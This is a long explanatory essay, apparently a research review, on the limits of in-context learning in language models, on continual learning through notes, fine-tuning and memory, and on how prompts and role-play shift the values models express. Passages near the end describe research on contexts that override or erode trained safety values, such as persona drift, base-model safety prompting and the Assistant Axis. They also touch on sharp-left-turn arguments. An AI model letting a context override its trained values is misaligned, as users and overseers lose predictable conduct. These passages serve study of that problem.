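Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and of matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. Byrnes imagines a language model whose training text contained no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Someone then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context. Could the model answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further? Byrnes predicts that it could not, however long it reasoned in writing. His argument has five premises:

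1. **Concepts depend on other concepts.** An eigenvector is a vector that a given matrix only rescales, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector.
2. **Some understanding has to come in order.** Nobody can make progress on eigenvectors before grasping matrix multiplication.
3. **A forward pass is short.** It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced.
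4. **The weights don't change between passes.** When the model writes its second word, the textbook is as foreign to its weights as when it wrote the first.
5. **Notes are only more text.** The model has to make sense of its own notes within a single pass, just as it does with the textbook.

If all five hold, a deep enough subject will need more steps than a pass contains, and no text could explain it to the model. A human student with the same books would also struggle at first, but her brain would change as she worked, and after some weeks she could understand sentences that had meant nothing to her before. Even if she could send her notes back to her earlier self, she would still have needed weeks of study to use them.

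Byrnes doesn't claim that this is mathematically impossible. He grants that a model could in principle imitate any computer by writing out each step, without understanding what the computer was doing, but he doesn't consider that a realistic way to learn. His argument therefore depends on how many sequential steps a subject requires and how many a forward pass can supply.

### How information moves between layers and tokens

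Suppose a context defines four invented words, one per line, and each word after the first is defined in terms of the one before. Assume that in each layer, a line can use one value already computed at an earlier line and apply its own rule to it.

| Line in the context | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blick is 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A dax is a blick plus 2 | ? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
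| A wug is twice a dax | ? | ? | 10 | 10 |
| A fep is a wug minus 1 | ? | ? | ? | 9 |

A network with only two layers never works out the last line, even with a longer context. It computes the 10 in its top layer, so no later layer can use the result.

Writing out intermediate values does help. A network's output comes from its top layer, so the two-layer network can copy out the third line and write its value, 10, after it. The 10 is then part of the text, so layer 1 can read it on the next pass, and the network can go on to 9.

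The network could also use fewer layers by combining rules before it knows the values. In layer 1, it could combine the last line's rule with the third line's to get "twice a dax, minus 1", while computing at the second line that a dax is 5. Layer 2 then gives 9. This way, each extra layer doubles the length of the chain the network can handle. But this works only because two rules of arithmetic combine into one short rule, and it is unclear whether the concepts of a new subject would combine as compactly.

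Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed a measure of this limit in 2026. The explainer *opaque serial depth* describes it as the longest computation a network can do without readable intermediate steps. For a transformer with L layers, it is about L steps, however much text the network reads. If the network writes T tokens, it can do up to about L × T steps in total, or 80,000 for 80 layers and 1,000 tokens. However, information can pass from a late layer back to an early one only through the written tokens, which carry at most about 17 bits each.

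In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) of Google DeepMind find the same weakness in tasks where a model has to follow a changing situation. Each new event pushes the model's record of the situation into a deeper layer, until no layers remain. They accept that written reasoning gets round the limit, but say it takes a lot of computation and memory.

### Can the model's notes replace new weights?

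A commenter named Alex replied to Byrnes, accepting the third premise but disputing the fifth. Suppose the model arrives at the concept of a matrix and writes a clear explanation of it. On later passes, the early layers process the explanation, and by the end of it the KV cache may hold a rich representation of the concept. Every later token can draw on that representation, so the cache serves the same purpose as updated weights. Alex thinks that current models are bad at this and that pretraining may not teach it. But reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, for trying several of them, and for noticing when one has not helped. Alex says this process might be very inefficient, but that humans also developed linear algebra inefficiently.

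Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, and that adding the model's own explanations only makes the textbook longer. He doesn't believe any textbook could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Alex finds it plausible that such a textbook exists for some near-future model.

A third participant pointed out a problem with using the cache in this way. The cached contents for each layer have been processed only by the layers below it. The most developed representations are therefore available only to the upper layers of later tokens, where few layers remain to build on them. Alex agreed with this description but thought models might manage anyway by writing out results in words.

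In the toy example, writing down 10 worked because the network already understood numbers, but no existing word stands for a concept that is new to the model. A good explanation puts the concept into familiar terms, which shortens the chain of steps but rarely reduces it to one. The disagreement is therefore about how many layers a well-explained new concept takes up. One participant who sided with Byrnes guessed that a pass has room for about ten steps of forming new concepts, or eight layers per step in an 80-layer model. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement. A limit of ten would be less restrictive than it sounds if a given sentence needs only a few of a subject's concepts at once.

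There is some evidence that a cache can act as weights. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trained a small KV cache in advance for a set of documents, so that the model could use it in place of the full one. The answers were as good as with the full cache, and the system could process 26 times as much in the same time. This shows that a cache can store a lot of usable knowledge. But *Cartridges* filled the cache through training, and Alex needs the model to fill it by reading and writing.

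The same participant asked what would happen if the first layer could also read the last layer's output for the previous token. New concepts could then pass from token to token without going through words. In a reply about such networks, Byrnes grants that a large enough internal state could in principle imitate another learner's changing weights, but he thinks training would never find such a solution in practice.

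Byrnes is equally sceptical of experiments in which a transformer imitates recordings of a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as the one by Laskin and colleagues. The imitator may have learned only the strategies in the recordings, and not how to find new ones. He proposes stopping the recordings before the algorithm has mastered the task, to see whether the imitator keeps improving beyond what they show. A commenter called glazgogabgolab offered a graph from a later paper as an example, then agreed that it wasn't one, but maintained that some frozen networks do learn tasks quite unlike those in their training. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network on 50-step recordings of a standard method for the lever problem, and it went on learning up to step 100. This is learning beyond the recordings, although choosing between levers doesn't require one concept to build on another.

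### The cost of a lifetime of context

Hardware sets a separate limit, because the KV cache grows with every token. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, the cache for the 100 million words of a childhood would take up about 44 terabytes. The model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, argue that no system with fixed hardware can learn over a lifetime in this way. Discarding the less important tokens is not enough, as they show with four instructions:

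x ← 5, y ← x + 5, x ← 3, z ← y + x

The right value of z is 13. A model that had dropped the third instruction would get 15. A record of the current values of x, y and z would avoid the error and would stay the same size however many instructions followed, so they want attention to merge its past into a fixed number of parameters. These would act as fast weights W. In a simple version, each new key k and value v would cause the update

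W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

where β is a step size. This is a step of gradient descent on the memory's error. The plain linear attention described earlier adds vkᵀ instead, without checking what the memory already returns. When it stored 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 10 under (0.6, 0.8), it returned 11 for the first key. With the corrected update and β = 1, the weights go from (5, 0) to (9.2, 5.6), so the first key returns 9.2. That is still wrong, but repeated updates on both pairs bring the weights towards (5, 8.75), which returns both values correctly.

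McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that these memories are not yet good enough. A linear memory can hold only as many unrelated key-value pairs as its keys have dimensions, which would be 128 if the keys were the size of Llama 3's. A small neural network can hold more, but updating it takes a lot of computation.

Solving the memory problem would not answer Byrnes, who expects in-context learning to fail even when the whole history fits in the context. The same change might help with both problems, though. If each update depends on what the memory already contains, a chain of computation can run from token to token as well as from layer to layer. But these updates must happen in order, while hardware is fastest when it processes many tokens in parallel, and McDermott and colleagues list parallel updates among their requirements. Some designs therefore update the long-term memory only once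 per block of text, which adds fewer steps to the chain.

### The evidence from AI mathematics

Byrnes thinks the behaviour of existing models supports his view. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which makes sense if understanding comes mainly from training. Models tend to do worse on large private code bases that resemble nothing on the internet. People doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and mathematicians seemed to agree that models had produced no useful new conceptual frames. Zahavy (2026) made a related argument in January in *LLMs can’t jump*, using the example of Einstein's general relativity. Zahavy argued that models can find patterns and carry out proofs but have no mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses.

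The point about mathematics has been much weaker since October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solution to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

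A result from November is harder still to explain as a recombination of known methods. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations for large n, where ω depends on the method. The method taught in schools has ω = 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found one with ω ≈ 2.81. OpenAI's system proved that the lowest possible value is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

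This is new linear algebra, but the models that produced it had already learned the subject in training. It is evidence about whether models can extend a field they know, not whether they can learn one from a book. If the weights stayed fixed while a model found the Unique Games proof, the model introduced an object that was not in its training and reasoned about it correctly through a long argument. That counts against the claim that models always fall back on known concepts. But one new construction in a field the model knows well may need only a few steps of new understanding, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns many new concepts that depend on one another. A finished proof also doesn't show which ideas the model formed in context and which came from training on related problems.

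A construction also differs from a conceptual frame. Matrices became a conceptual frame because people in many fields could think with them. Aaronson wrote a day after the release, when it appeared that nobody had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, so it was too early to tell whether other mathematicians would reuse the ideas in them.

The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, bears more directly on the value of notes. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models and that it runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. At ten tokens a line, it would fill more than 170 contexts of a million tokens, so later parts must have relied on earlier results without the whole argument in view. A checked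 theorem works like the 10 in the toy example, since a model can use the result without repeating the proof. When another commenter cited an earlier system that proved theorems, Byrnes objected that the models had used Lean to find out which proofs were right, whereas people developed mathematics without such help. The objection is fair for subjects that have no checker, but in mathematics written results can evidently support progress well beyond what fits in one context.

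### Models trained on old text

A direct test needs a model that was not trained on the subject it is supposed to learn from context. The closest attempt so far used programming. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. They gave this model and smaller ones like it example functions in Python, then asked for new functions and allowed 100 attempts at each.

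The models solved some of the problems, but far fewer than models of the same design trained on web text. Every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most striking case, the context contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation. Results improved slowly but steadily with scale.

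These results look like what Byrnes would expect, but they are only a weak test of his argument. The model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf* lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is too short for a textbook. The models also lacked the long reinforcement learning on written reasoning that Alex's reply depends on. The filtering was imperfect too, since the largest model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. Other models of this type are even smaller. *GPT-1905*, for example, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Old text is scarce, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

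Filtering linear algebra out of modern text would allow a larger model, but it would also remove much of physics, statistics and computer graphics. Inventing a subject avoids that problem. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) uses unfamiliar physics and tests separately whether a model can infer the laws, formulate them, make predictions and review its reasoning. A model can still rely on the ordinary physics it knows, so the invented subject would have to be deep as well as unfamiliar.

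An experiment could test the two positions by asking questions that depend on increasingly long chains of new concepts and letting the model write without a length limit before answering. If Byrnes is right, accuracy should collapse beyond a certain chain length, no matter how much the model writes. If Alex is right, a model trained to explain things to itself should handle longer chains the more it writes.

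## What happens when learning is carried from one context to the next?

When a session ends, the model loses what it learned there, much as most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans partly escape this loss by teaching one another, which may be why human abilities have grown so much faster than human genes have changed. If so, carrying learning from one context to the next could matter a great deal for AI. Developers can also write what a model learned in a context into its weights, an option that evolution lacks.

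### Culture and discarded learning

Quintin Pope made the argument about culture in 2023, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* A "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities, so sudden and broad that existing safety methods stop working. People who expect one often point out that evolution slowly built human brains, which then achieved far more in a few thousand years than evolution had. Pope thinks this happened because culture began to preserve some of what brains learned, nearly all of which had been lost at death. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. If even one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, he calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

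He sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers use most of their computation on one large run, and what gradient descent learns in that run stays in the weights. To repeat the human jump, they would have to let an inner learner run for billions of steps, delete it, adjust the outer process once, and start again.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that animals had been passing on learning long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. These neurons look like a high-capacity channel for imitation. He found it suspicious that evolution would have left the benefit unused if preserving learning was so valuable and the means already existed. He suggested that culture may instead have started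 a second evolutionary search that led to discoveries such as fire and trade.

Pope replied that the older channels were saturated, so they gave each generation a fixed advantage that never grew. A simple model shows the difference:

next stock = r × current stock + new learning

Here r is the share of inherited knowledge that survives each handover. If every generation adds one unit and r is 0.5, the stock of knowledge never exceeds 2 units. At r = 0.9 the ceiling is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 1 there is no ceiling. Animals could therefore have inherited learning for millions of years without accumulating much, as Pope says. But the model doesn't explain why humans retained more, which was Kulveit's other complaint. In the model, a small improvement in retention can raise the ceiling a lot when r is already high, and that could apply to AI systems too.

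*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes the conclusion. Pope allows that AI could advance very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks these closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, the process Pope credits with the human jump. He adds that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely count that as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the actual history must be some evidence for one.

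Pope answered that the human jump is evidence for a general tendency only if it would have been less likely without one, and that culture made it nearly certain either way. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on being confident that culture was the cause. Someone who gives Pope's explanation a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the jump was unlikely otherwise, should consider the jump about twice as probable with a general tendency as without one. For that person, the jump is weak evidence of a general tendency.

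### Is in-context learning a discarded store?

Kulveit thought current AI did waste learning. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening another chat window and checking whether the model had retained it. Another commenter on Pope's argument replied that training used far more computation than sessions did, so even preserving everything learned in context would not unlock a process more powerful than gradient descent.

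Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, because training also computes gradients. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a session of a million tokens uses roughly one part in 45 million of its training computation. Reasoning at length makes such sessions more common, but any single session still uses far less computation than training.

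All the sessions together use as much computation as training once users have generated or submitted 45 trillion tokens. If 100 million users each used 10,000 tokens a day, that would take 45 days. So the commenter's claim holds for a single session, but it can fail for a popular model over its whole period of use, and sooner if the model reasons at length.

This still leaves a much smaller store than the one Pope describes. The ratio is around one, or perhaps ten or a hundred, rather than a billion, and many sessions repeat work done in others. Developers already preserve some of this learning. In reinforcement learning, a model reasons through a problem in context, and training then adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely.

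### Notes and summaries

The simplest way to carry learning over is to have the model write it down. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a two-part system. After each task, the model adds a few short "memories", such as a company's preference for German, to a file that every later session loads into its context. It also writes longer documentation that later sessions can search as needed.

The essay estimates how long the short file would last. If half of a million-token context is reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens remain for memories. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each would fill that in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would take 500 days, by which time a newer model could probably compress the notes or hold more of them.

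Notes preserve facts, instructions and lessons that the model can put into words. People can read and correct the notes, and a newer model can use them. But the next session loses everything the model left out, including details that did not yet seem important. Choosing what to write down is hard because the model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself would not know. Models may also misuse the notes they receive. According to one essay, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up irrelevant ones.

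Training could improve how well models carry learning between contexts. The essay proposes having one copy of a model write notes, then scoring the notes by how well later copies perform with them on similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for longer notes. The author has not tested the idea. Such training also wouldn't answer Byrnes's objection that notes are only more text.

Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, works in much the same way, except that the model usually writes the summary because it has run out of space. The summary preserves the main points of the work but loses exact wording and minor details. If each new summary retained 90 per cent of the previous one, only about 12 per cent of the original material would remain after 20 rounds. Keeping the full documents on disk avoids this loss, provided that the model looks things up when it needs them.

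Both methods resemble human culture more than genetic inheritance. The model's weights, its "genome", stay the same, and in each new session it learns from text written in earlier ones. A commenter on the essay points out that developers may collect notes published on the web as training text for the next model. What one model learned in a session can then become part of another model's starting point, whereas books don't change the genes a human baby is born with.

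### Writing a context into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on records of past sessions stores what it learned in its weights. The knowledge then takes up no space in the context, and the model can use it without looking it up. But the model may use it less flexibly than it would if the same material were in its context, as Lampinen and colleagues found in their experiments with fictional celebrities. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had.

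Researchers still disagree about how serious this damage is. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks in earlier research. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. However, an early 2026 article in Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Lampinen sees a bigger weakness in cumulative learning, where each skill should make the next one easier to learn.

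Developers can limit the damage with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. B could be 8,192 × 8 and A could be 8 × 8,192, which together make about 131,000 numbers. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Its small size limits what it can change, so it suits minor adjustments better than large new skills.

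In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), the model makes such changes during a task by turning its experience into training examples and using them to update a temporary LoRA adapter. The researchers also train the original model to produce examples that make these updates useful. This is still meta-learning, but the fast learning now changes weights as well as activations.

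Context distillation trains a model to behave without a context as it did with one. For many questions x about a context C, the training minimises the average of

KL( p(answer | C, x; w₀) ‖ p(answer | x; w) )

where w₀ are the original weights, w are the new ones, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the context says that femp are more dangerous than glon. The original model, with the context in front of it, can answer that glon are less dangerous than femp, and the new weights learn to give that answer too. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sentence might not achieve this.

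The method preserves the conclusions the model drew from the context. It can lose the exact wording, the source of each fact, and anything the training questions didn't cover. The formula from Dherin and colleagues implies that distillation has to find one weight change that works for all the questions, which is why it needs many of them.

Running a separate training process for every document takes time. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026, avoids this by training a second network to read a document and produce the LoRA addition in one step. The second network learns from many documents how to approximate context distillation. The language model can then answer questions about a new document without its text in the context. However, the model has only the information that the second network encoded in a small weight change, and it can't check details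 against the text.

A system from Google Research combines several of these methods. According to IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model holds new information in short-term memory while "awake". It then stops taking input and "sleeps" in two phases. First, training adds new parameters and distils the short-term memory into the long-term weights. Then, in "dreaming", the model generates practice examples, selects the useful ones and trains on them with reinforcement learning. According to the report, the system lost almost no performance as it learned several unfamiliar languages in stages, and it handled contexts of up to about 10 million tokens.

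With all these methods, weights no longer correspond to genes. A mouse that learns a maze cannot pass the route to its offspring through its DNA, but a developer can train what a model learned in one session into the weights that every later session starts with. When many copies of the model receive the new weights, this resembles the inheritance of acquired traits, which Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected. It is more like the consolidation of memories during sleep if a single assistant receives them and keeps working.

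### Different changes need different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating the model Qwen3-8B as its tasks changed. GEPA, for instance, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. SDFT changes the weights but uses the previous version of the model as a teacher, which discourages large changes. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

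The first test covered three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, financial questions and biology. GEPA raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain was lost once the method moved on to biology. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The result was different for facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The researchers tested the model on these and on facts that had stayed the same, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matches the correct one. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because it mixed new facts with the model's old beliefs. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a comparable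 loss on the unchanged ones.

GRPO did badly in a third test, which asked whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. A single report is weak evidence of this, so the rewards were noisy. SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 62 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign of accumulated knowledge, but SDFT's accuracy on past years stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The same pattern could appear if the model had started predicting "up" more often and more shares rose in the later years.

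In the last test, which was closer to ordinary work, a model completed linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A growing file of written advice raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40 per cent, although it learned from a stronger model's successful attempts rather than its own experience. Success fell steeply on longer tasks with both methods.

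The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is having only one prompt. On the same sequence of three subjects, GEPA's performance on the earlier ones fell by 11.8 points after biology, and GRPO's fell by 8.3. The paper's own method, which evolves a repertoire instead of a single prompt, lost only 0.3 points in its best setting. It also learned the financial task better than GRPO did, though not the other two. Skills stored as text may therefore last quite well if new instructions don't overwrite the old ones. Both comparisons need repeating on larger models that reason at length.

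Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue for using text and weights together. They say that a frozen model can't adapt to deep changes in its environment, and that an external memory must either keep growing or discard information. In their design, a model learns quickly from its context and from a searchable long-term memory. Periodic training transfers general lessons from that memory into the weights, while individual facts can stay outside. This division of labour is plausible, and the email tests support each half of it separately, but Dorovatas and colleagues propose the design without testing it.

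### Deployed systems in late 2026

Whether today's AI products learn continually depends partly on how "learning" is defined. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts any use of experience to update a model's weights or stored information as continual learning, so a chatbot that keeps notes about a user qualifies. *Transformer* reserves "learning" for changes to the weights and compares a chatbot with notes to the man in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories.

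By the stricter definition, continual learning was still mainly a research topic in late 2026. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. But in October, according to IT之家, Google still described mainstream models as largely static after release. In November, Downes wrote in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) that a new paper by Fan and colleagues might come to mark a turning point. Their 27-billion-parameter model can adjust its own weights, and in the main test it repaired a deliberately broken version of itself. Restoring a lost ability is easier to check than gaining a new one, so the test doesn't show that the model could learn a job this way.

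Developers also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a user's birthday is hard to find in a model's weights or delete from them, and that most deployed systems therefore use stores that people can inspect. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that weight updates leave no record of where a change came from, which makes planted false information hard to detect. Weight updates also complicate safety testing, because the model people use is no longer the one developers tested. Separate weights for each customer would also take more computation, because servers could no longer run many users' requests through the same weights at once.

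Most products therefore carry learning over in two ways: notes pass from one session to the next within seconds, and a new model with better weights arrives every few months. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that the weights could be updated more often. If developers trained each day's lessons into a new copy of the model overnight and switched users to it in the morning, the result would be hard to distinguish from a single model that kept learning.

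## How far can a context change the values a model expresses?

People form values during their lives, and the fifth claim in the lifetime analogy is that a model's values form in its context too. Researchers have mostly tested the weaker claim that a context changes the values a model expresses, meaning those it states or shows.

A context can change the values a model expresses in three ways. It can give values to a model that shows no settled ones, which researchers measure by comparing the model's answers with those of a version trained to be an assistant. It can override values the model learned in training, which they measure by counting harmful answers with and without the context. It can also weaken values over a long interaction, which they measure by asking the same questions early and late in the interaction.

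### Installing values in an untuned model

A language model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, has learned only to continue text. If a user asks it a question, it may answer, repeat the question or add more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually by fine-tuning it on sample conversations and then applying reinforcement learning based on human preferences.

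Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to get the same result from a context alone. Their prompt, called URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three questions with carefully written answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. One answer responds to a cruel request by pointing out the ethical problem and suggesting something constructive. The researchers tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions, including 200 designed to draw out harmful answers, and had OpenAI's models score the responses from 1 to 5.

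| Model | Set-up | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base model, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| | Base model, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| | Base model, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| | Post-trained version | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base model, no examples | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| | Base model, one example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| | Base model, three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| | Post-trained version | 4.50 | 5.00 |

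In the larger model, the description and a single example raised the safety score close to the maximum, even though the example was about renewable energy. The model can't have learned how to handle harmful requests from a list of energy sources, so the prompt must have evoked a kind of character that the model had already learned from its training text. This is closer to task recognition than to task learning.

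Lin and colleagues think post-training itself does little more than this. They took answers from a post-trained Llama 2 and compared each token with the base model's predictions at that position. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the differences involved words such as "However" and "sorry", so they conclude that post-training mainly teaches a style. But a token count understates the change, because a single "cannot" near the start can decide whether a model helps with a harmful request. The base model also had the post-trained model's answer up to that point as context to imitate.

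*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap between prompting and post-training. The researchers used MT-Bench, which scores answers to a question and a follow-up out of ten. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the post-trained GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Examples that included follow-up questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, so part of the weakness came from the lack of follow-ups in the original examples. When the researchers used the same high-quality examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups.

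*RIDE* (2025) reports that better-chosen examples let the base version of Mistral 7B beat its post-trained version on three datasets. The post-trained version is a fairly weak baseline, since it was one of only two post-trained models that URIAL had already beaten on first questions in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

However, MT-Bench measures usefulness more than values. Zhao and colleagues found that removing URIAL's list of principles, which includes honesty and harmlessness, made no significant difference to the scores, so the scores can't show whether the prompt led the model to adopt those principles. Lin and colleagues' safety scores are better evidence, but they come from single requests and don't show whether the values would last through a conversation.

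### Assigned roles and how they fade

A prompt can also give a post-trained model a role, such as a historical figure or a character from a novel. To see how this affects the model's stated values, researchers often use questionnaires from psychology. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire with language models. The questionnaire has 40 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. Their answers give scores for the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence (care for the people close to you), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), power, tradition and hedonism.

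In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave this questionnaire to 21 models while the models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Before each questionnaire, the model exchanged a few messages about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess. None of these topics should affect anyone's values, so if Gandalf values benevolence more than another character does after a chat about chess, he should still do so after a chat about jokes.

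The researchers ranked the characters on each value and calculated how well the rankings from different conversations agreed. The highest correlation was 0.43 when models played fictional characters and 0.50 when they played real people. Studies that followed people over time found correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, so the values models expressed in their roles were less stable across conversation topics than human values were over two to eight years.

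The models also kept to their roles less well as conversations grew longer. For the steadiest model, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, and the characters' values became more alike. When the same model had no role to play, the order of its own ten values was much steadier, with a correlation of 0.84 between topics. Longer conversations did not reduce that correlation, so in this model the values that came from training lasted better than those that came from the prompt.

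Other studies found the same pattern. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used the first message of a 100-turn conversation to make a model strongly favour or strongly oppose benevolence. In both cases its answers gradually returned towards neutral, slightly faster when the prompt had opposed benevolence. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, then used a test question to check whether one of them still followed its own. It found significant drift within eight rounds, according to the review of earlier work in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). One proposed explanation is that the instructions receive less attention as the conversation grows. The review also cites a study in which models that forgot a user's instructions eventually returned to their default behaviour.

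Later models may hold a role better. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared the values that simulated people expressed in their first two conversations with those they expressed over their whole history. By its strict measure, values changed in only 1.9 per cent of the people simulated by GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent of those simulated by the small model Gemma 4 E4B. Even so, the simulated population's mix of values differed from the one the researchers had intended.

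### Stated values and actions

A questionnaire answer may not show what a model would do. Kovač and colleagues also had the models' fictional characters decide how many coins to give a beggar. Characters with higher benevolence scores tended to give more, but even in the best model the correlation was below 0.3. The model was also deciding how many imaginary coins a character in a story would give, which may be weak evidence of how it would handle a user's money.

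*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with the values expressed in text they wrote. In 12 comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, the questionnaire scores for prosocial traits rose in 11, while the scores based on the models' writing rose in seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes on the questionnaire were almost unrelated to the changes in the writing.

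How well self-reports match behaviour also depends on the task. On one measure in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.67 for honesty and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game, but negative (−0.59) on a test of implicit associations. In people, psychologists find that self-control is linked to avoiding risks, and agreeableness to flattery. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that both links were weak or absent in language models.

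*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that self-reported values only weakly matched choices in both humans and models. Models could reliably say which action fits which value, but they became less consistent when they had to act out the value as a character. A model may therefore score poorly in a role-playing study because it has trouble playing the character.

### Overriding trained values

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how playing a role changes a model's activations. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the model's average activations as an ordinary assistant. They call the resulting direction in the activations the Assistant Axis. The dot product of this direction with the activations gives a score for how much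 the model is behaving like its usual self.

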